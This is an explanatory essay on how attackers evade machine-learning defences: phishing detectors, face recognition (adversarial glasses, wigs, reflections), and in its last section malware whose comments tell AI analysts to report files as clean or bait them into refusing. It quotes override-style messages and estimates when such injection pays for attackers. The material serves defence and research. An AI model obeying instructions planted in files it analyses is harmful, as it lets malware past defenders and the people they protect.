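One reason real attackers may not bother with a particular model is that it is only part of what stands in their way. Apruzzese and colleagues illustrate this with Facebook, where one of them worked on the systems that fight spam. Suppose a spammer wants to post a pornographic picture with a link. Research papers usually imagine him altering the picture until a classifier accepts it, but at Facebook he has to get past four layers of defence:

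1. The automation layer looks for actions by scripts and bots. It also stops anyone who sends many test posts in a short time.
2. The access layer checks whether the person obtained the account legitimately, since most abuse comes from fake or stolen accounts.
3. The activity layer looks for unusual behaviour, such as posting very quickly or contacting people in an odd pattern.
4. The application layer examines the content, including whether the picture shows nudity.

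A blocked spammer usually can't tell which layer of Facebook's defences caught him. He may also get different responses to the same post, because Facebook can ban him, remove the post, ask him to prove he is human, or wait before acting. The layers also share information, so an account that looks slightly suspicious may be allowed fewer posts.

A spammer could evade the activity layer by posting as rarely as an ordinary user. Facebook accepts this risk because each spam post earns very little on average, so someone who posts that rarely will make hardly any money. The same reasoning does not apply to phishers who target a bank's customers, because one stolen password may earn them a good deal.

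### Two contests

Skilled attackers did much better in contests that gave them precise feedback. In the 2021 anti-phishing contest, organisers gave competitors ten phishing pages and asked them to change the HTML, without altering how the pages looked, so that seven detectors would accept them. Each detector returned the probability that a page was phishing, and the page evaded the detector if that probability was below 0.1. Teams scored a point for each detector that each page evaded, and the number of queries broke ties.

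Four teams achieved the maximum of 70 points.

| Final place | Queries | Day of last submission |
|---|---|---|
| First | 320 | 42 |
| Second | 343 | 41 |
| Third | 608 | 12 |
| Fourth | 9,982 | 42 |

Submitting all ten pages to all seven detectors takes at least 70 queries. The winners used fewer than five times that number, the fewest in the contest. However, the third-placed competitor worked alone and finished in 12 days, while the winners were two people who submitted their last pages on the final day of the six-week contest. Apruzzese and colleagues call this an eightfold increase in time, but two people over six weeks is 84 person-days, which is seven times 12, and nobody recorded how many hours anyone worked. The fourth team probably automated most of its attack, so its nearly 10,000 queries may have taken little effort.

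The competitors also responded to each other. The winners said they had considered copying the detectors, which would have taken many queries, but changed their minds when they saw how few the leader had used. They relied instead on detailed knowledge of HTML. Without the public ranking, they might have chosen the method that needed more queries but less labour. Phishers don't compete to use the fewest queries, so they have no reason to make the same choice unless probing the detector carries a penalty.

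In a similar malware contest in 2020, competitors first built detectors and then tried to get 50 malicious programs past them. The winning detector combined machine learning with signatures of known malware and a layer designed to detect attackers who were testing it. It stopped 77 per cent of the malware competitors submitted. The winning attackers still got all 50 programs past every detector, mainly by hiding each one inside another program.

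Unlike the phishers in July 2022, all these attackers could see the detectors' scores. The contests therefore show that experts can beat such detectors without gradients if they get good feedback, but not that criminals could do the same to a commercial system that gives them almost none.

### What research papers assume

Apruzzese and colleagues also reviewed 88 papers on attacks against machine learning or defences against such attacks, selected from the 1,549 papers that four leading security conferences published from 2019 to 2021. Nearly three-quarters of the 88 focused on attacks, and about half concerned evasion. Eighty-nine per cent considered only neural networks, although companies also use simpler models. Sixty-three per cent ran experiments on images, while only 5 per cent covered malware, phishing or network intrusion.

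About 80 per cent of the papers tested only models that the researchers had built themselves. None of the papers that tested real systems used one like Facebook's or the phishing detector, where the attacker may not know whether or why the system has acted. Most papers said only that the attacker receives "a probability".

Even the terms for an attacker's knowledge were inconsistent. One paper's "white-box" attacker knew the model but not the training data, and another paper called almost the same attacker "gray-box". A company that wanted to know whether an attack could work against its system would have to check how each paper used the terms.

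More than half the papers measured the cost of an attack or defence in some way, but 27 per cent did not mention cost at all. According to Apruzzese and colleagues, only three gave the cost in money, and those figures covered expenses such as equipment and queries, not people's time. The reviewers stress that each paper may be sound, but they criticise the field as a whole for leaving the conditions that most criminals face largely unstudied.

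In *Raze to the Ground*, Montaruli, Demetrio and colleagues (2023) attacked detectors that read a page's HTML and evaded all of them with 30 queries. Such detectors measure, among other things, the share of a page's links, pictures and similar elements that come from other websites. A share above 30 per cent suggests phishing, and one below 15 per cent suggests a harmless page. Suppose 4 of a page's 10 elements come from elsewhere. If the phisher adds 17 invisible links to his own site, the share falls from 40 per cent to just under 15 per cent, and the page looks the same to visitors.

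The program tried many such changes and kept the ones that lowered the detector's score. This is optimisation without gradients, and it requires seeing the score after every query. It would not work against a detector that uses only the page's appearance, because it was designed to leave the appearance unchanged. To fool that kind of detector, the phisher usually has to change something the visitor can also see.

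### Do evasive pages still fool people?

Draganovic and colleagues tested this with 18 real phishing pages that had reached Sigma's analysts. They advertised a survey about "website content" and did not mention phishing. The 126 participants looked at screenshots of these pages and two genuine ones, and rated from 1 to 5 how much they agreed that each showed a popular brand's page.

The average rating for the phishing pages was about 4. The first page closely copied Instagram's login page, and 92 per cent of the 103 German-speaking participants rated it 4 or 5. Only 41 per cent gave one of those ratings to a crude imitation of Netflix near the end. People who knew a brand were slightly more likely to accept a fake page, and people with a strong interest in computing were somewhat more sceptical.

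These ratings probably overstate the danger. Most of the hundreds of pages that Sigma supplied were poorly made, but the researchers deliberately chose both good and bad imitations for the survey. Someone may also agree that a page belongs to a popular brand without being willing to type in a password. Because the survey included no ordinary phishing pages, it couldn't show whether evading the detector had made the pages less convincing.

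Yuan, Hao and colleagues (2024), in *Are Adversarial Phishing Webpages a Threat in Reality?*, made that comparison. They told 470 people that the study was about phishing and asked each to judge 15 screenshots. Half the participants saw genuine pages and ordinary phishing pages. The other half saw genuine pages, phishing pages from the collection of 100, and pages that the researchers had altered to evade their own detector.

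| Type of phishing page | Share of judgements that recognised it as phishing |
|---|---|
| Ordinary phishing page | 51% |
| Real evasive page | 63% |
| Altered by researchers: spelling mistakes | 85% |
| Altered by researchers: extra images at the bottom, visible password or new background | 50–56% |

People recognised the real evasive pages as phishing more easily than ordinary phishing pages, so the disguise seems to have lost the phishers some victims. The comparison isn't exact, because the evasive pages imitated only eight of the 15 brands and were not altered versions of the ordinary pages. They may have been easier to recognise only because their makers were worse at copying.

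Even so, evasion may help the phisher overall. Suppose 10 per cent of ordinary phishing pages get past a detector and 40 per cent of evasive ones do. If 100 people each follow a link to a different ordinary page, 10 reach the page and about 5 are fooled. With evasive pages, 40 reach the page and about 15 are fooled. If people recognise phishing pages at these rates, evasion helps as long as it makes a page at least a third more likely to get past the detector. Spelling mistakes help much less, since pages containing them would fool only 6 of the 40.

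Participants' comments help explain the difference. When people called a page phishing, they most often mentioned its text. Only 9 per cent of comments on the real evasive pages mentioned the logo, which phishers often altered. Logos matter a great deal to the detector but apparently less to visitors. The experiment with new backgrounds suggests that a phisher can make even a large visual change without alarming people if the text stays the same.

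The participants were looking for phishing, so they probably recognised more of it than they would have in ordinary life. Yuan and colleagues treat their results as an upper limit on how well people recognise phishing.

### What defenders worry about

Companies have shown little interest in attacks on their models. Apruzzese and colleagues cite a 2020 survey of 28 companies, in which most respondents didn't know how to answer questions about such attacks and were mainly worried about poisoning. When researchers asked practitioners in 2022 about protecting their models, the general reply was "Why do so?"

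Konstantin Berlin, head of AI at the security firm Sophos, gave a more considered version of this answer in an online discussion that Apruzzese and colleagues reproduce. He saw no reason to give this kind of attack priority, because many simpler ones already got past detectors. He also thought the main difficulty in such an attack was "building a tool that can create a diverse set of attacks" without leaving an obvious common mark, rather than calculating the changes. He bet that Sophos would block most published attacks within hours if someone used them on a large scale.

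Battista Biggio, whose PDF attack appeared in the previous section, replied that he had wanted to show that some kinds of model were much less secure than others, and had never set out to defeat a whole commercial product. Apruzzese and colleagues think the two men were discussing different attackers. Berlin had in mind criminals who attack thousands of people, which gives a company many examples to learn from. Researchers often imagine someone who attacks quietly and may need to succeed only once.

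A later survey of 271 industrial practitioners compared the six most-studied kinds of attack with how companies use AI. All six could apply to some real systems, but studies often assumed that attackers had information they could seldom get. Some researchers have gone further and argued that such attacks are unlikely in most businesses.

That may be true of most businesses, but it could mislead a company that sells a phishing detector. A model that forecasts a shop's sales may have no attackers, while everyone who builds a phishing page has a reason to evade the detector. Companies also differ in how well they hide their models. The phishing detector was hidden from its attackers, but Apruzzese and colleagues cite a study of mobile apps in which 41 per cent of those using machine learning did nothing to protect their models. An attacker could copy one of these models from his own phone and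 practise evading it.

The company that has to pay for a better detector may not be the one that loses money when the detector fails. If criminals get past a security product and hold a customer's data to ransom, the customer usually bears the loss. The supplier's contract often protects it, and it may even earn money by helping with the recovery. Apruzzese and colleagues recommend comparing the cost of a defence with the likelihood and damage of the attack, but the result depends on whether one counts the supplier's costs and losses or the customer's.

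### If better disguises become cheap

Costs also explain why phishers might change their methods. Suppose a page is worth $200 to a phisher if it gets past the detector. Cropping the logo costs $5 in labour and succeeds 40 per cent of the time, so he makes $75 on average. An optimised page succeeds 90 per cent of the time but costs $300 in expert labour, so he loses $120 on average.

Improving the detector would not necessarily make the phisher optimise his page. If cropping worked only 10 per cent of the time, he would still make $15 on average, whereas he would lose $120 by optimising. But if an AI tool could produce the optimised page for $20, he could expect to make $160 and would switch even if the detector stayed the same. The choice phishers made at July 2022 prices is therefore weak evidence of what they would do at lower prices.

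AI tools could plausibly reduce the effort that Berlin considered most important, since they can write software that produces many different versions of a page. Phishing kits, which are ready-made packages for building fake pages, already automate some of this variation. Push Security's *Visual obfuscation* describes kits that generate a page's layout, background, logo and colours afresh so that the page doesn't match the detector's stored pictures. One kit, NakedPages, also gives the page a random title. A kit's author does the work once, and each customer gets the disguises without needing to understand the detector.

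This variation is still not optimisation, because a kit can change colours at random without learning which ones work. It could become optimisation if the kit recorded which versions stayed online longest and produced more like them. To find out whether phishers do this, a security company would need analysts to examine a random sample of the pages its detector allowed, as well as those it scored as uncertain.

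## People who deceive face recognition

Like a phisher, someone who wants to fool a face recognition system often has to get past people as well as software. Heavy make-up may defeat a bank's face recognition system, but it will also attract the guard's attention. The attacker also has less control than a phisher over what the software receives. He can change his appearance, but the picture also depends on the lighting, his distance from the camera and the angle of his head.

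### Avoiding recognition and passing as someone else

*Accessorize to a Crime* (Sharif, Bhagavatula and colleagues, 2016) distinguishes two goals. In dodging, the attacker wants the system to mistake him for anyone else. In impersonation, he wants it to mistake him for a specific person. A shoplifter banned from a store wants to dodge its cameras, while a thief with a stolen phone has to impersonate the owner to unlock it. A follow-up, *Adversarial Generative Nets* (Sharif, Bhagavatula and colleagues, 2018), calls impersonation "targeted" because the attacker chooses the label he wants the system to assign.

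If a system knows 100 people, a dodger succeeds when it mistakes him for any of the other 99, while an impersonator succeeds only when it mistakes him for his chosen target. Impersonation is never easier than dodging, because anyone who passes as somebody else has also avoided being recognised as himself.

Many systems also reject a match if their confidence in it is below a threshold. An operator who raises this threshold to keep impostors out makes it easier for people to dodge, or avoid being recognised as themselves. Suppose a disguised man's picture scores 40 per cent as his target, 35 per cent as a stranger and 25 per cent as himself. Without a threshold, the system identifies him as the target. With a threshold of 85 per cent, it names nobody, so he fails to impersonate the target but would have succeeded if he had only wanted to dodge.

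### Printed eyeglass frames

Sharif and colleagues printed patterned eyeglass frames as a disguise that a person could wear without looking suspicious. Their attacker had white-box access to the neural networks he was trying to fool. One was an existing network that recognised 2,622 celebrities. The researchers trained two more, which recognised 10 and 143 people, and included themselves in both because a person can only dodge a network that has been trained to recognise him.

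Let *x* be a photo of the attacker, *r* the change he makes to it and *f*(*x* + *r*) the network's probabilities for each person it knows. The loss *L*(*f*(*x* + *r*), *c*) is low when the network favours person *c*. To impersonate a target *t*, the attacker looks for the *r* that will

minimise *L*(*f*(*x* + *r*), *t*).

To dodge, he uses his own identity, *s*, and reverses the sign:

minimise −*L*(*f*(*x* + *r*), *s*).

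This lowers the probability that the system assigns to the attacker's own identity, and he does not care whose probability rises instead. He can solve both problems by gradient descent, as in the PDF attack.

When the simulated attacker could alter any pixel of the face in a digital photo, he achieved both goals every time. The changes averaged only 1.7 units of colour per pixel, but printing and scanning a pattern introduced an average error of 22.9 units, which would have swamped them. The researchers therefore confined the changes to the frames, about 6.5 per cent of the picture, where the colours could be as bold as necessary. For frames that someone would really wear, they extended the objective:

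minimise Σ *L*(*f*(*x* + *r*), *t*) + *κ*<sub>1</sub> *TV*(*r*) + *κ*<sub>2</sub> *NPS*(*r*).

The sum covers a set of photos of the wearer, so that one pattern works despite small changes in pose. *TV*, or total variation, measures how sharply neighbouring pixels differ:

*TV*(*r*) = Σ √[(*r<sub>i,j</sub>* − *r<sub>i</sub>*<sub>+1,</sub>*<sub>j</sub>*)<sup>2</sup> + (*r<sub>i,j</sub>* − *r<sub>i,j</sub>*<sub>+1</sub>)<sup>2</sup>].

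Keeping it low produces smooth patches of colour, which look more natural and can be captured by a camera. *NPS*, the non-printability score, penalises colours that the printer cannot produce. It multiplies together the distances between each pixel's colour and 30 printable colours, then adds up the products for all the pixels. If a printer could produce only two shades of grey, 0.2 and 0.8, a pixel of 0.8 would score 0 and a pixel of 0.5 would score 0.3 × 0.3 = 0.09. The constants *κ*<sub>1</sub> and *κ*<sub>2</sub> set the weight of each penalty.

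Calculating a pattern took up to about four and a half hours on a laptop, and printing it cost about 22 cents. Three of the researchers, Lujo Bauer, Sruti Bhagavatula and Mahmood Sharif, then wore the frames in front of a camera. The table shows the share of photos in which each succeeded.

| Wearer | People the network knew | Dodging | Impersonation | Impersonation with a threshold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
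| Bauer | 10 | 100% | 88% (as Milla Jovovich) | 48% |
| Bhagavatula | 10 | 97% | 88% (as Sharif) | 75% |
| Sharif | 10 | 80% | 16% (as Clive Owen) | 0% |
| Bauer | 143 | 100% | 100% (as John Malkovich) | 100% |
| Bhagavatula | 143 | 100% | 16% (as Colin Powell) | 0% |
| Sharif | 143 | 100% | 100% (as Carson Daly) | 100% |

Dodging worked at least as well as impersonation in every row. The difficulty of impersonation depended heavily on the pair of faces, and the researchers chose the targets at random. A 16 per cent success rate might be enough for an attacker who can try a door as often as he likes, but not if the door's system applies the threshold, because none of those photos passed it. The smaller network's threshold of 85 per cent also rejected about 8 per cent of genuine photos.

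Sharif could not dodge the smaller network with frames of the normal size. He needed frames that covered 10 per cent of the picture, which were easier to notice. The network had probably learned to associate glasses with him, because he was the only person in its training photos who wore them. The test was also easy, since three people with neutral expressions stood at a fixed distance from the camera in a room without outside windows. Nobody tested whether bystanders would find the glasses odd.

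### What an outsider needs to know

The same researchers tried Face++, a commercial service whose workings they could not see. They trained it on the ten people from the smaller network. For each photo, it returned the three most likely names with confidence scores. Randomly coloured glasses were enough to dodge it in several photos, so a person might dodge such a system without knowing anything about it.

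Impersonation required a search. A program tried 25 colourings of the glasses at a time and gave each one the value

(target's rank) × (top score) / (target's score).

If the target came second with a score of 30 and the leader had 60, the value was 2 × 60/30 = 4. It fell to 1 when the target came first. If the target was not among the three names, the scores could not be used to tell which colouring was closer to the target. The program then aimed at someone on the list, because the target might appear along the way.

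All four attempted impersonations succeeded, after an average of 25 to 134 queries. But the researchers drew these glasses only on digital photos, and the program needed the scores to guide it. An attacker who cannot query the system has to rely on a surrogate model. In tests with *FACESEC*, a framework for evaluating face recognition systems, knowing the design of the real network helped such an attacker significantly more than knowing its training data.

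### Tests on newer systems

The glasses are now mainly of historical interest. *Face De-Identification* (2026), a survey, reports that research on physical attacks against face recognition began with them. It also reports that flat accessories are less effective against commercial systems and that anti-spoofing checks, which look for signs of a fake face, can detect them. Three-dimensional printed coverings have done better, evading four commercial anti-spoofing services, two mobile systems and two access control systems, but they require special equipment and a precise fit.

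An attacker can evade a commercial face recognition camera even without inside knowledge of it. In *From Pixels to Reality*, Leonenkova, Shumitskaya and colleagues (2026) had five volunteers hold a phone near their mouths, displaying a pattern calculated on three surrogate models. The camera failed to identify the volunteers in 56 per cent of 125 trials. Patterns from earlier studies worked in 24 to 28 per cent of trials, and a blank screen or random pattern did not work. The best pattern used the same smoothness penalty as the glasses. A version without the penalty worked in 48 per cent of trials, although the researchers had expected the penalty to matter less on a screen than on paper. A guard would almost certainly notice someone holding a phone in this position.

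Face paint is another option. *Adversarial Camouflage* (Borsukiewicz, Lunghi and colleagues, 2026) reports simulations in which one pattern of chevrons reduced the accuracy of the network it was designed for to under 4 per cent, but left two other networks at 71 and 83 per cent. In tests on 20 volunteers, real paint had less effect than in the simulations.

*Ghost Attack* (Fitzsimmons and Czajka, 2026) compared evasion and impersonation on five openly available face matchers. The researchers placed a sheet of glass in front of the camera so that it reflected a second person's face over the first. Between 35 and 45 per cent of the video frames were not recognised as the original person, but at most 9.3 per cent matched the person in the reflection. One matcher, ArcFace, accepted 25 per cent of frames as some third person and only 7 per cent as the intended one. With a stricter matching threshold,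 ArcFace accepted no frames as the intended person, but its evasion rate stayed at 43 per cent.

They also report that the reflection got past three anti-spoofing programs about 80 to 96 per cent of the time. This is weak evidence that the reflection fooled the programs, because the faces were photos on a laptop screen rather than live people, and the programs accepted at least 90 per cent of those photos without the reflection.

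### Wigs and forged licences

ID.me is an American company that checks people's identities online for government agencies. In the second half of 2020, according to Vassilev and colleagues, it found more than 80,000 attempts to fool its checks. To claim unemployment benefits during the COVID-19 pandemic, people wore masks, used deepfakes (fake images or videos made with AI) or showed pictures and videos of someone else.

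A New Jersey man filed benefit claims in California under stolen names. According to court papers cited in the Sacramento Bee's *Zookeeper, Chauffeur Among 78 Phony IDs Used By Man In Benefits Scam* (2022), he submitted forged driving licences and photos of himself in a curly wig. He looked the same in at least 78 claims, whatever the age or sex of the person he was impersonating, and the state approved about 68 of them. Prosecutors then believed he had sought $2.5 million. When a court sentenced him in 2023, the U.S. Attorney's Office for the Eastern District of California put the total at more than $7.5 million from at least 180 claims, with losses of at least $3.4 million (*New Jersey Man Sentenced to 6.75 Years in Prison*).

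He also wore the wig in the photos on the forged licences, according to a Washington Post report quoted in beSpacific's *ID.me gathers lots of data besides face scans*. A program that compared his photo with the licence would therefore have correctly found the same man in both, and the mistake was to accept the forged licence. He did not need to look like his victims, because he had replaced the picture the system would check him against.

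A man who applies 78 times has a reason to evade face recognition if someone compares his applications with each other. CyberScoop's *Documents shed light on ID.me's messaging to states about powerful facial recognition* reports that in February 2021 ID.me began comparing each new applicant's photo with its whole database to catch people who opened several accounts. Wearing a different wig each time might have helped him against that search, but wearing the same one would not have. ID.me had also identified him by December 2020, so he had probably started wearing the wig before the search existed.

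### Is a wig an attack on machine learning?

Vassilev and colleagues list both the 80,000 attempts and the wigs as real-world evasion attacks. But they define adversarial machine learning as the study of attacks that exploit the "statistical, data-based nature" of machine learning systems, and a forged licence does not obviously do that. One way to apply this narrower definition is to count an attack only if a face matcher that never confused two people would have stopped it.

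| What the attacker does | Would a perfect face matcher stop him? | Attack on machine learning, narrowly defined? |
|---|---|---|
| Wears calculated glasses to pass as someone else | Yes | Yes |
| Wears a wig to escape a search for duplicate accounts | Yes | Yes, if the wig causes the search to miss him |
| Shows the victim's photo, or wears a mask of the victim | No, because the face on display is the victim's | Only if he also fools an anti-spoofing check that uses machine learning |
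| Puts his own photo on a forged licence | No, because both pictures show him | Only if he also fools a document check that uses machine learning |

The same wig may or may not be part of an attack on machine learning. Sharif and colleagues clearly carried out such an attack in a separate test on digital photos, where they combined a blond wig, a winter hat and other accessories with small calculated colour changes. This prevented a common program from finding a face in any of 20 photos.

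Specialists in biometrics use the term "presentation attack", defined in the international standard ISO/IEC 30107, for attacks that involve what someone presents to the sensor. *Intentional Electromagnetic Interference Attacks on Facial Recognition* (2026) describes research on such attacks as covering printouts, replayed videos, accessories and masks. Fitzsimmons and Czajka put 3D masks and calculated glasses in the same category, although the masks and glasses work for different reasons.

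A broad definition suits an agency that wants to know how much money it is losing, since a forged licence costs it as much as a pair of glasses designed to fool a face matcher. It also covers the phishers who cropped logos. The narrow definition is more useful for choosing a remedy. Training the matcher on thousands of such glasses would not have stopped the man in the wig, but checking his licences against the state's records might have.

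The choice of definition greatly affects incident counts. Under the broad definition, one company faced more than 80,000 attacks on machine learning in six months. Vassilev and colleagues do not break that figure down by method, so the number under the narrow definition could be close to zero. The full figure therefore does not prove that criminals exploit flaws in face recognition models, though counting only calculated disguises may lead someone to conclude that face recognition has hardly any attackers.

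The 80,000 figure also counts attempts rather than people. If everyone had tried 78 times, about 1,000 people could have made them all. ID.me sells protection against fraud, so it has an interest in large numbers. Vice's *Facial Recognition Failures Are Locking People Out of Unemployment Systems* reports that estimates of national unemployment fraud attributed to ID.me's chief executive rose from $100 billion to $400 billion within months. He disputed the lowest figure and said that the company had gathered more data as it screened more claimants. The 80,000 figure also leaves out any attempts that ID.me didn't notice.

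## Malware authors who write messages to AI analysts

Malware authors can now try asking a detector to let their files through, which the attackers described so far could not do. This is possible because some security tools use language models to examine suspicious files, and a language model follows instructions written in ordinary English.

### How a file's text reaches the model

*Ignore all instructions and read this blog* (Fetterman, 2026), written for Talos, the threat research group of the network company Cisco, describes the new detector as a pipeline, a series of programs that each pass their output to the next. The first step extracts text from the file. A script is a program stored as readable text, so the extracted text includes its comments, which are notes for human readers that the computer skips. In a compiled program, the readable text is scattered among the machine code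 and consists mostly of strings such as web addresses and error messages. The pipeline sends the extracted text to a language model and asks it, for example, to say whether the file is malicious or to explain to an analyst what part of it does.

The model receives the analyst's request and the file's text together. Cisco Talos describes one arrangement for analysing programs in which the software passes all the necessary information to the model in the same query. The model has to work out which sentences come from the analyst and which from the file, whereas a person who finds a note in a suspicious script saying that the script is safe knows that the script's author wrote it. Developers can mark where the file begins and ends, but as ESET's *GuardBreaker* (September 2026) explains, current models have no dependable boundary between trusted instructions and untrusted content. Security researchers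 use the term indirect prompt injection for an attack that hides instructions in material a model will process for someone else.

Older detectors did not have this weakness. A naive Bayes filter would add the weights of the note's words to its score, but no sentence could change how it treated the rest of the file. The note is also very easy to add. An attacker disguising an Android app had to insert code without breaking the app, but a comment can't break anything because the computer never runs it.

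### Asking for a harmless verdict

*In the Wild* (Check Point Research, June 2025) describes an early attempt to mislead AI analysts with a message inside a malware file. The message told any AI model to forget its earlier instructions, behave like a calculator and report that it had found no malware. According to a report in the AI Incident Database, the security company Check Point tried the file on its own language model and on OpenAI's GPT-4.1, and both continued with their analysis. The file looked like an experiment or a detached component, and Check Point could only speculate about why the file's author had included the message.

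Fetterman traces the practice to FRUITSHELL, a short script that gives an attacker remote control of a computer. A comment at the top tells AI systems that they needn't analyse the file because it only generates prime numbers, though nothing in the script does so. Over the next 15 months, Fetterman found the same comment, word for word, in nine other scripts by at least four other actors. None of these scripts was a version of FRUITSHELL. Some were simple, but the comment also appeared in an advanced collection of scripts that Talos calls ROZESHELL.

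The copying shows that the message is easy to reuse, but it is little evidence that the message works. A malware author usually can't see the verdict of a defender's model, so he can't tell whether the message helped. Pasting it in takes a few seconds, and he may think even a very small chance of success is worth that.

FRUITSHELL is one of four malware families that Fetterman studied, along with PLOTSAFE, HOLLOWCLAD and MANTLEMAZE. The four families had 84 distinct samples between them from January 2025 to July 2026. Their messages range from simple comments to what Cadieux (2026), in *Making sure the checks get printed*, calls "template spraying", which is meant to trick specific language models. MANTLEMAZE also exploits flawed drivers, the programs that let an operating system control hardware, to switch off security software.

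Talos looks for such files with a toolkit called CAIRN. According to *Introducing CAIRN* (Fetterman, 2026), the toolkit searches information that scanning services already hold about files, such as the text they contain and how they behaved in earlier tests, so nobody has to download or run the malware. One of its filters looks for text addressed to AI analysis systems. The 84 samples are good evidence that several groups use the technique, but they can't be used to estimate what share of all malware contains such messages. The search may also miss unusually worded messages.

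### How often the messages work

Fetterman reports that in Talos's tests, the best techniques steered the outcome in the attacker's favour in about 35 per cent of runs. Cadieux gives the same figure for the techniques in general, which makes them sound more effective, since the average would have been lower than the best.

How much a message contributed also depends on how many malicious files the model would have missed without it. If a model misses 5 per cent of malicious files without a message and 35 per cent with one, the message accounts for 30 percentage points. If the model misses 30 per cent without a message and 35 per cent with one, the message accounts for only 5.

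Cloudflare's *Adversarial deception* (2026) tests how messages to AI analysts affect language models' judgments of malicious code. Cloudflare runs its customers' programs on its own network and uses language models to check them for abuse. In March 2026 its researchers found a script containing thousands of lines of notices telling AI, in several languages, that the code was safe. They then added similar comments to 100 known malicious or abusive scripts and had seven language models judge the results in 18,400 queries.

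Without the comments, the models detected about 67 per cent of the scripts on average. A moderate number of comments reduced one cheap model's detection rate from 90 to 67 per cent. A very large number often increased detection, and some models treated so many assurances of innocence as a sign of fraud. With that many comments, another cheap model flagged 91 per cent of the scripts, and the rate for one of the more capable models rose from 67 to 76 per cent.

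Cloudflare concluded that the messages work best when they make up a tiny part of a file. Average detection fell to 53 per cent in such cases, and rose to 99 per cent when comments took up a large part. But the length of the scripts may explain much of this difference. The models caught nearly all the malicious code in small scripts and missed most of it in very large ones, with or without comments. The same comments make up a smaller share of a longer script, so a low share often went with a long script that the models would have misjudged anyway. The fall from 90 to 67 per cent is better evidence that the messages themselves can work, because it compares one model's results with and without them.

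The test also included no harmless scripts, so it couldn't measure false positives. A model that flagged every script with a note to AI would have scored 100 per cent, but it would also have flagged scripts by honest developers who leave notes for AI coding assistants. One model flagged malicious scripts 14 percentage points more often when the comments were in Russian. Such a detector might also wrongly flag more scripts by honest programmers who write their comments in Russian.

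Neither test shows the most that a more determined malware author could achieve. He can probably practise on some of the models defenders use, since anyone can rent many of them, although he won't know the exact instructions a defender gives the model. The attackers in *The Attacker Moves Second* succeeded by adapting to each defence, which someone who only copies FRUITSHELL's comment hasn't done.

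### A message that the defender can read too

Fetterman argues that defenders can always find these messages, because they must be in plain text for the model to act on them. Cadieux advises security teams to treat commands addressed to analysis systems as suspicious in themselves.

Adding a message hurts the attacker if the defender has a good enough way to search for such messages. Suppose a model misses 10 per cent of malicious files without a message and 35 per cent of those with one, and the defender also blocks any file in which a search finds a message. If the search finds half the messages, 17.5 per cent of the files with messages get through, which is still better for the attacker than 10 per cent. If it finds 80 per cent of them, only 7 per cent get through, which is worse for the attacker than leaving the message out. Adding a message stops helping once the search finds more than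 about 71 per cent of them.

Even text that is always visible to the defender can be hard to classify. A search for fixed phrases would find all nine scripts that copied FRUITSHELL's comment, but it could miss the same request in other words or another language. A search broad enough to catch every wording would also flag some harmless files, including developers' notes to coding assistants.

### Asking for a refusal

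In August 2026 ESET reported a different kind of message, in a script that the Russia-aligned group UAC-0099 had used early in an attack on a target in Ukraine. The script was meant to download and install MATCHBOIL, a program that only this group uses to bring in more malware. The script's comments contained an unrelated request for help with building a nuclear weapon. According to Help Net Security's *Russian hackers plant nuclear weapon prompt in malware* (2026), the group typically targets transport and energy companies, and has passed targets on to Sandworm, a group linked to Russian military intelligence.

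ESET named the technique GuardBreaker. Developers train language models to refuse dangerous requests, and the attackers apparently hoped that a model would refuse this one and stop before it reached the malicious code. They did not need to deceive the model about the script. The comment suggests that UAC-0099 expected the target to use AI in its defences. In other recent attacks, the group's malware had checked whether well-known analysis tools were running.

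FRUITSHELL's author wants a false negative, so his message is an integrity attack. GuardBreaker aims for a refusal, which contains no verdict. That makes it closer to an availability attack, which Vassilev and colleagues describe as disrupting access to a service. It is unusually narrow, because UAC-0099 needs the service to fail only for its own file.

Whether a refusal helps the attacker depends on what the pipeline does with refused files. Suppose he gets a harmless verdict 20 per cent of the time when he writes a message to obtain one, and a refusal 60 per cent of the time when he tries for that instead. If the pipeline lets through every file that the model has not labelled malicious, he should try for a refusal, because three times as many of his files will get through. But if the pipeline sends every refused file to an analyst who recognises 95 per cent of malware, trying for a refusal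 gets only 3 per cent of his files through, so he should try for a harmless verdict. A malware author who doesn't know which kind of pipeline he faces has a reason to try both.

Someone has apparently written malware that contains messages to AI analysts. ESET cites two security companies' reports on a campaign that put malicious packages into PyPI, a public library of Python code. Socket found false system instructions and text meant to trigger a refusal, placed ahead of the malicious code. StepSecurity found a message telling any model to ignore the malicious code and report the package as clean. In another case, a package repeated one flattering sentence tens of thousands of times, apparently to fill the limited amount of text that a model can process at once, so that it would never reach the malicious code.

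A model may also fail to give a usable answer without refusing. When Cloudflare's researchers added a very large number of comments, two of the more capable models sometimes returned garbled text or refusals. The researchers excluded badly formed answers when they calculated detection rates for different shares of comments. The 99 per cent rate for scripts full of comments therefore applies only to usable answers. A pipeline that let scripts through when the model gave no usable answer would have stopped a smaller share.

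Nobody has publicly identified a product that GuardBreaker fooled. BugsToday's *Russian Malware Is Trying to Attack Your AI Security Analyst* (2026), from a small security news site, made this point in September, and ESET's own account describes what the attackers were attempting without saying that it worked. The tests by Talos and Cloudflare show that messages can change what some models conclude, but not that a message has got malware past a named company's defences in a real attack. A successful case might stay secret, since a company whose product let malware through has little reason to announce it.

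### Treating the text as evidence

Fetterman recommends building malware analysis pipelines that always treat text inside a file as evidence and never as an instruction, rather than removing AI from the analysis. If a comment claims that a script generates prime numbers, for example, the model should compare that claim with the code and count it against the file if the claim is false. Cloudflare similarly suggests checking what the text says about a program against what the program does.

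Telling the model to handle the file this way is not enough, because the model may fail to separate that instruction from the ones in the file. Cloudflare also recommends removing comments before the model sees a script. This would have removed GuardBreaker's decoy without affecting the malicious code. But it would also have removed a strong clue that the script was malicious, so a pipeline should search the comments for messages to AI before deleting them. Deleting comments also doesn't remove a message stored as ordinary text inside the program, which is harder to remove without damaging the code being analysed.

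BugsToday says that a pipeline should escalate any file that produces a refusal or a garbled answer, and never count a refusal as a clean result. This closes the gap that GuardBreaker tries to use, but ESET warns that attackers could cause delays by steering AI tools towards actions that need human review. Suppose a team can examine 200 files a day and normally receives 50 refusals a day. An attacker who submits 1,000 files with decoy requests would fill its queue for about a week, and could send the file he cares about in the middle.

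Most refused files therefore need to go to another automatic check first. The pipeline could remove the comments and ask the model again, or run the file in a sandbox, an isolated computer where it can do no harm, and watch what it does. A decoy request in a comment has no effect on a sandbox because it doesn't change what the program does. Juraj Janosik, who leads ESET's work on AI, told Help Net Security that AI analysis needs other layers behind it, such as behavioural analysis and human experts. He said some of these layers may be cheaper and more reliable than trying to solve every problem with complex models. ESET sells products with many such layers, but its advice fits this weakness.

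### How much malware this involves

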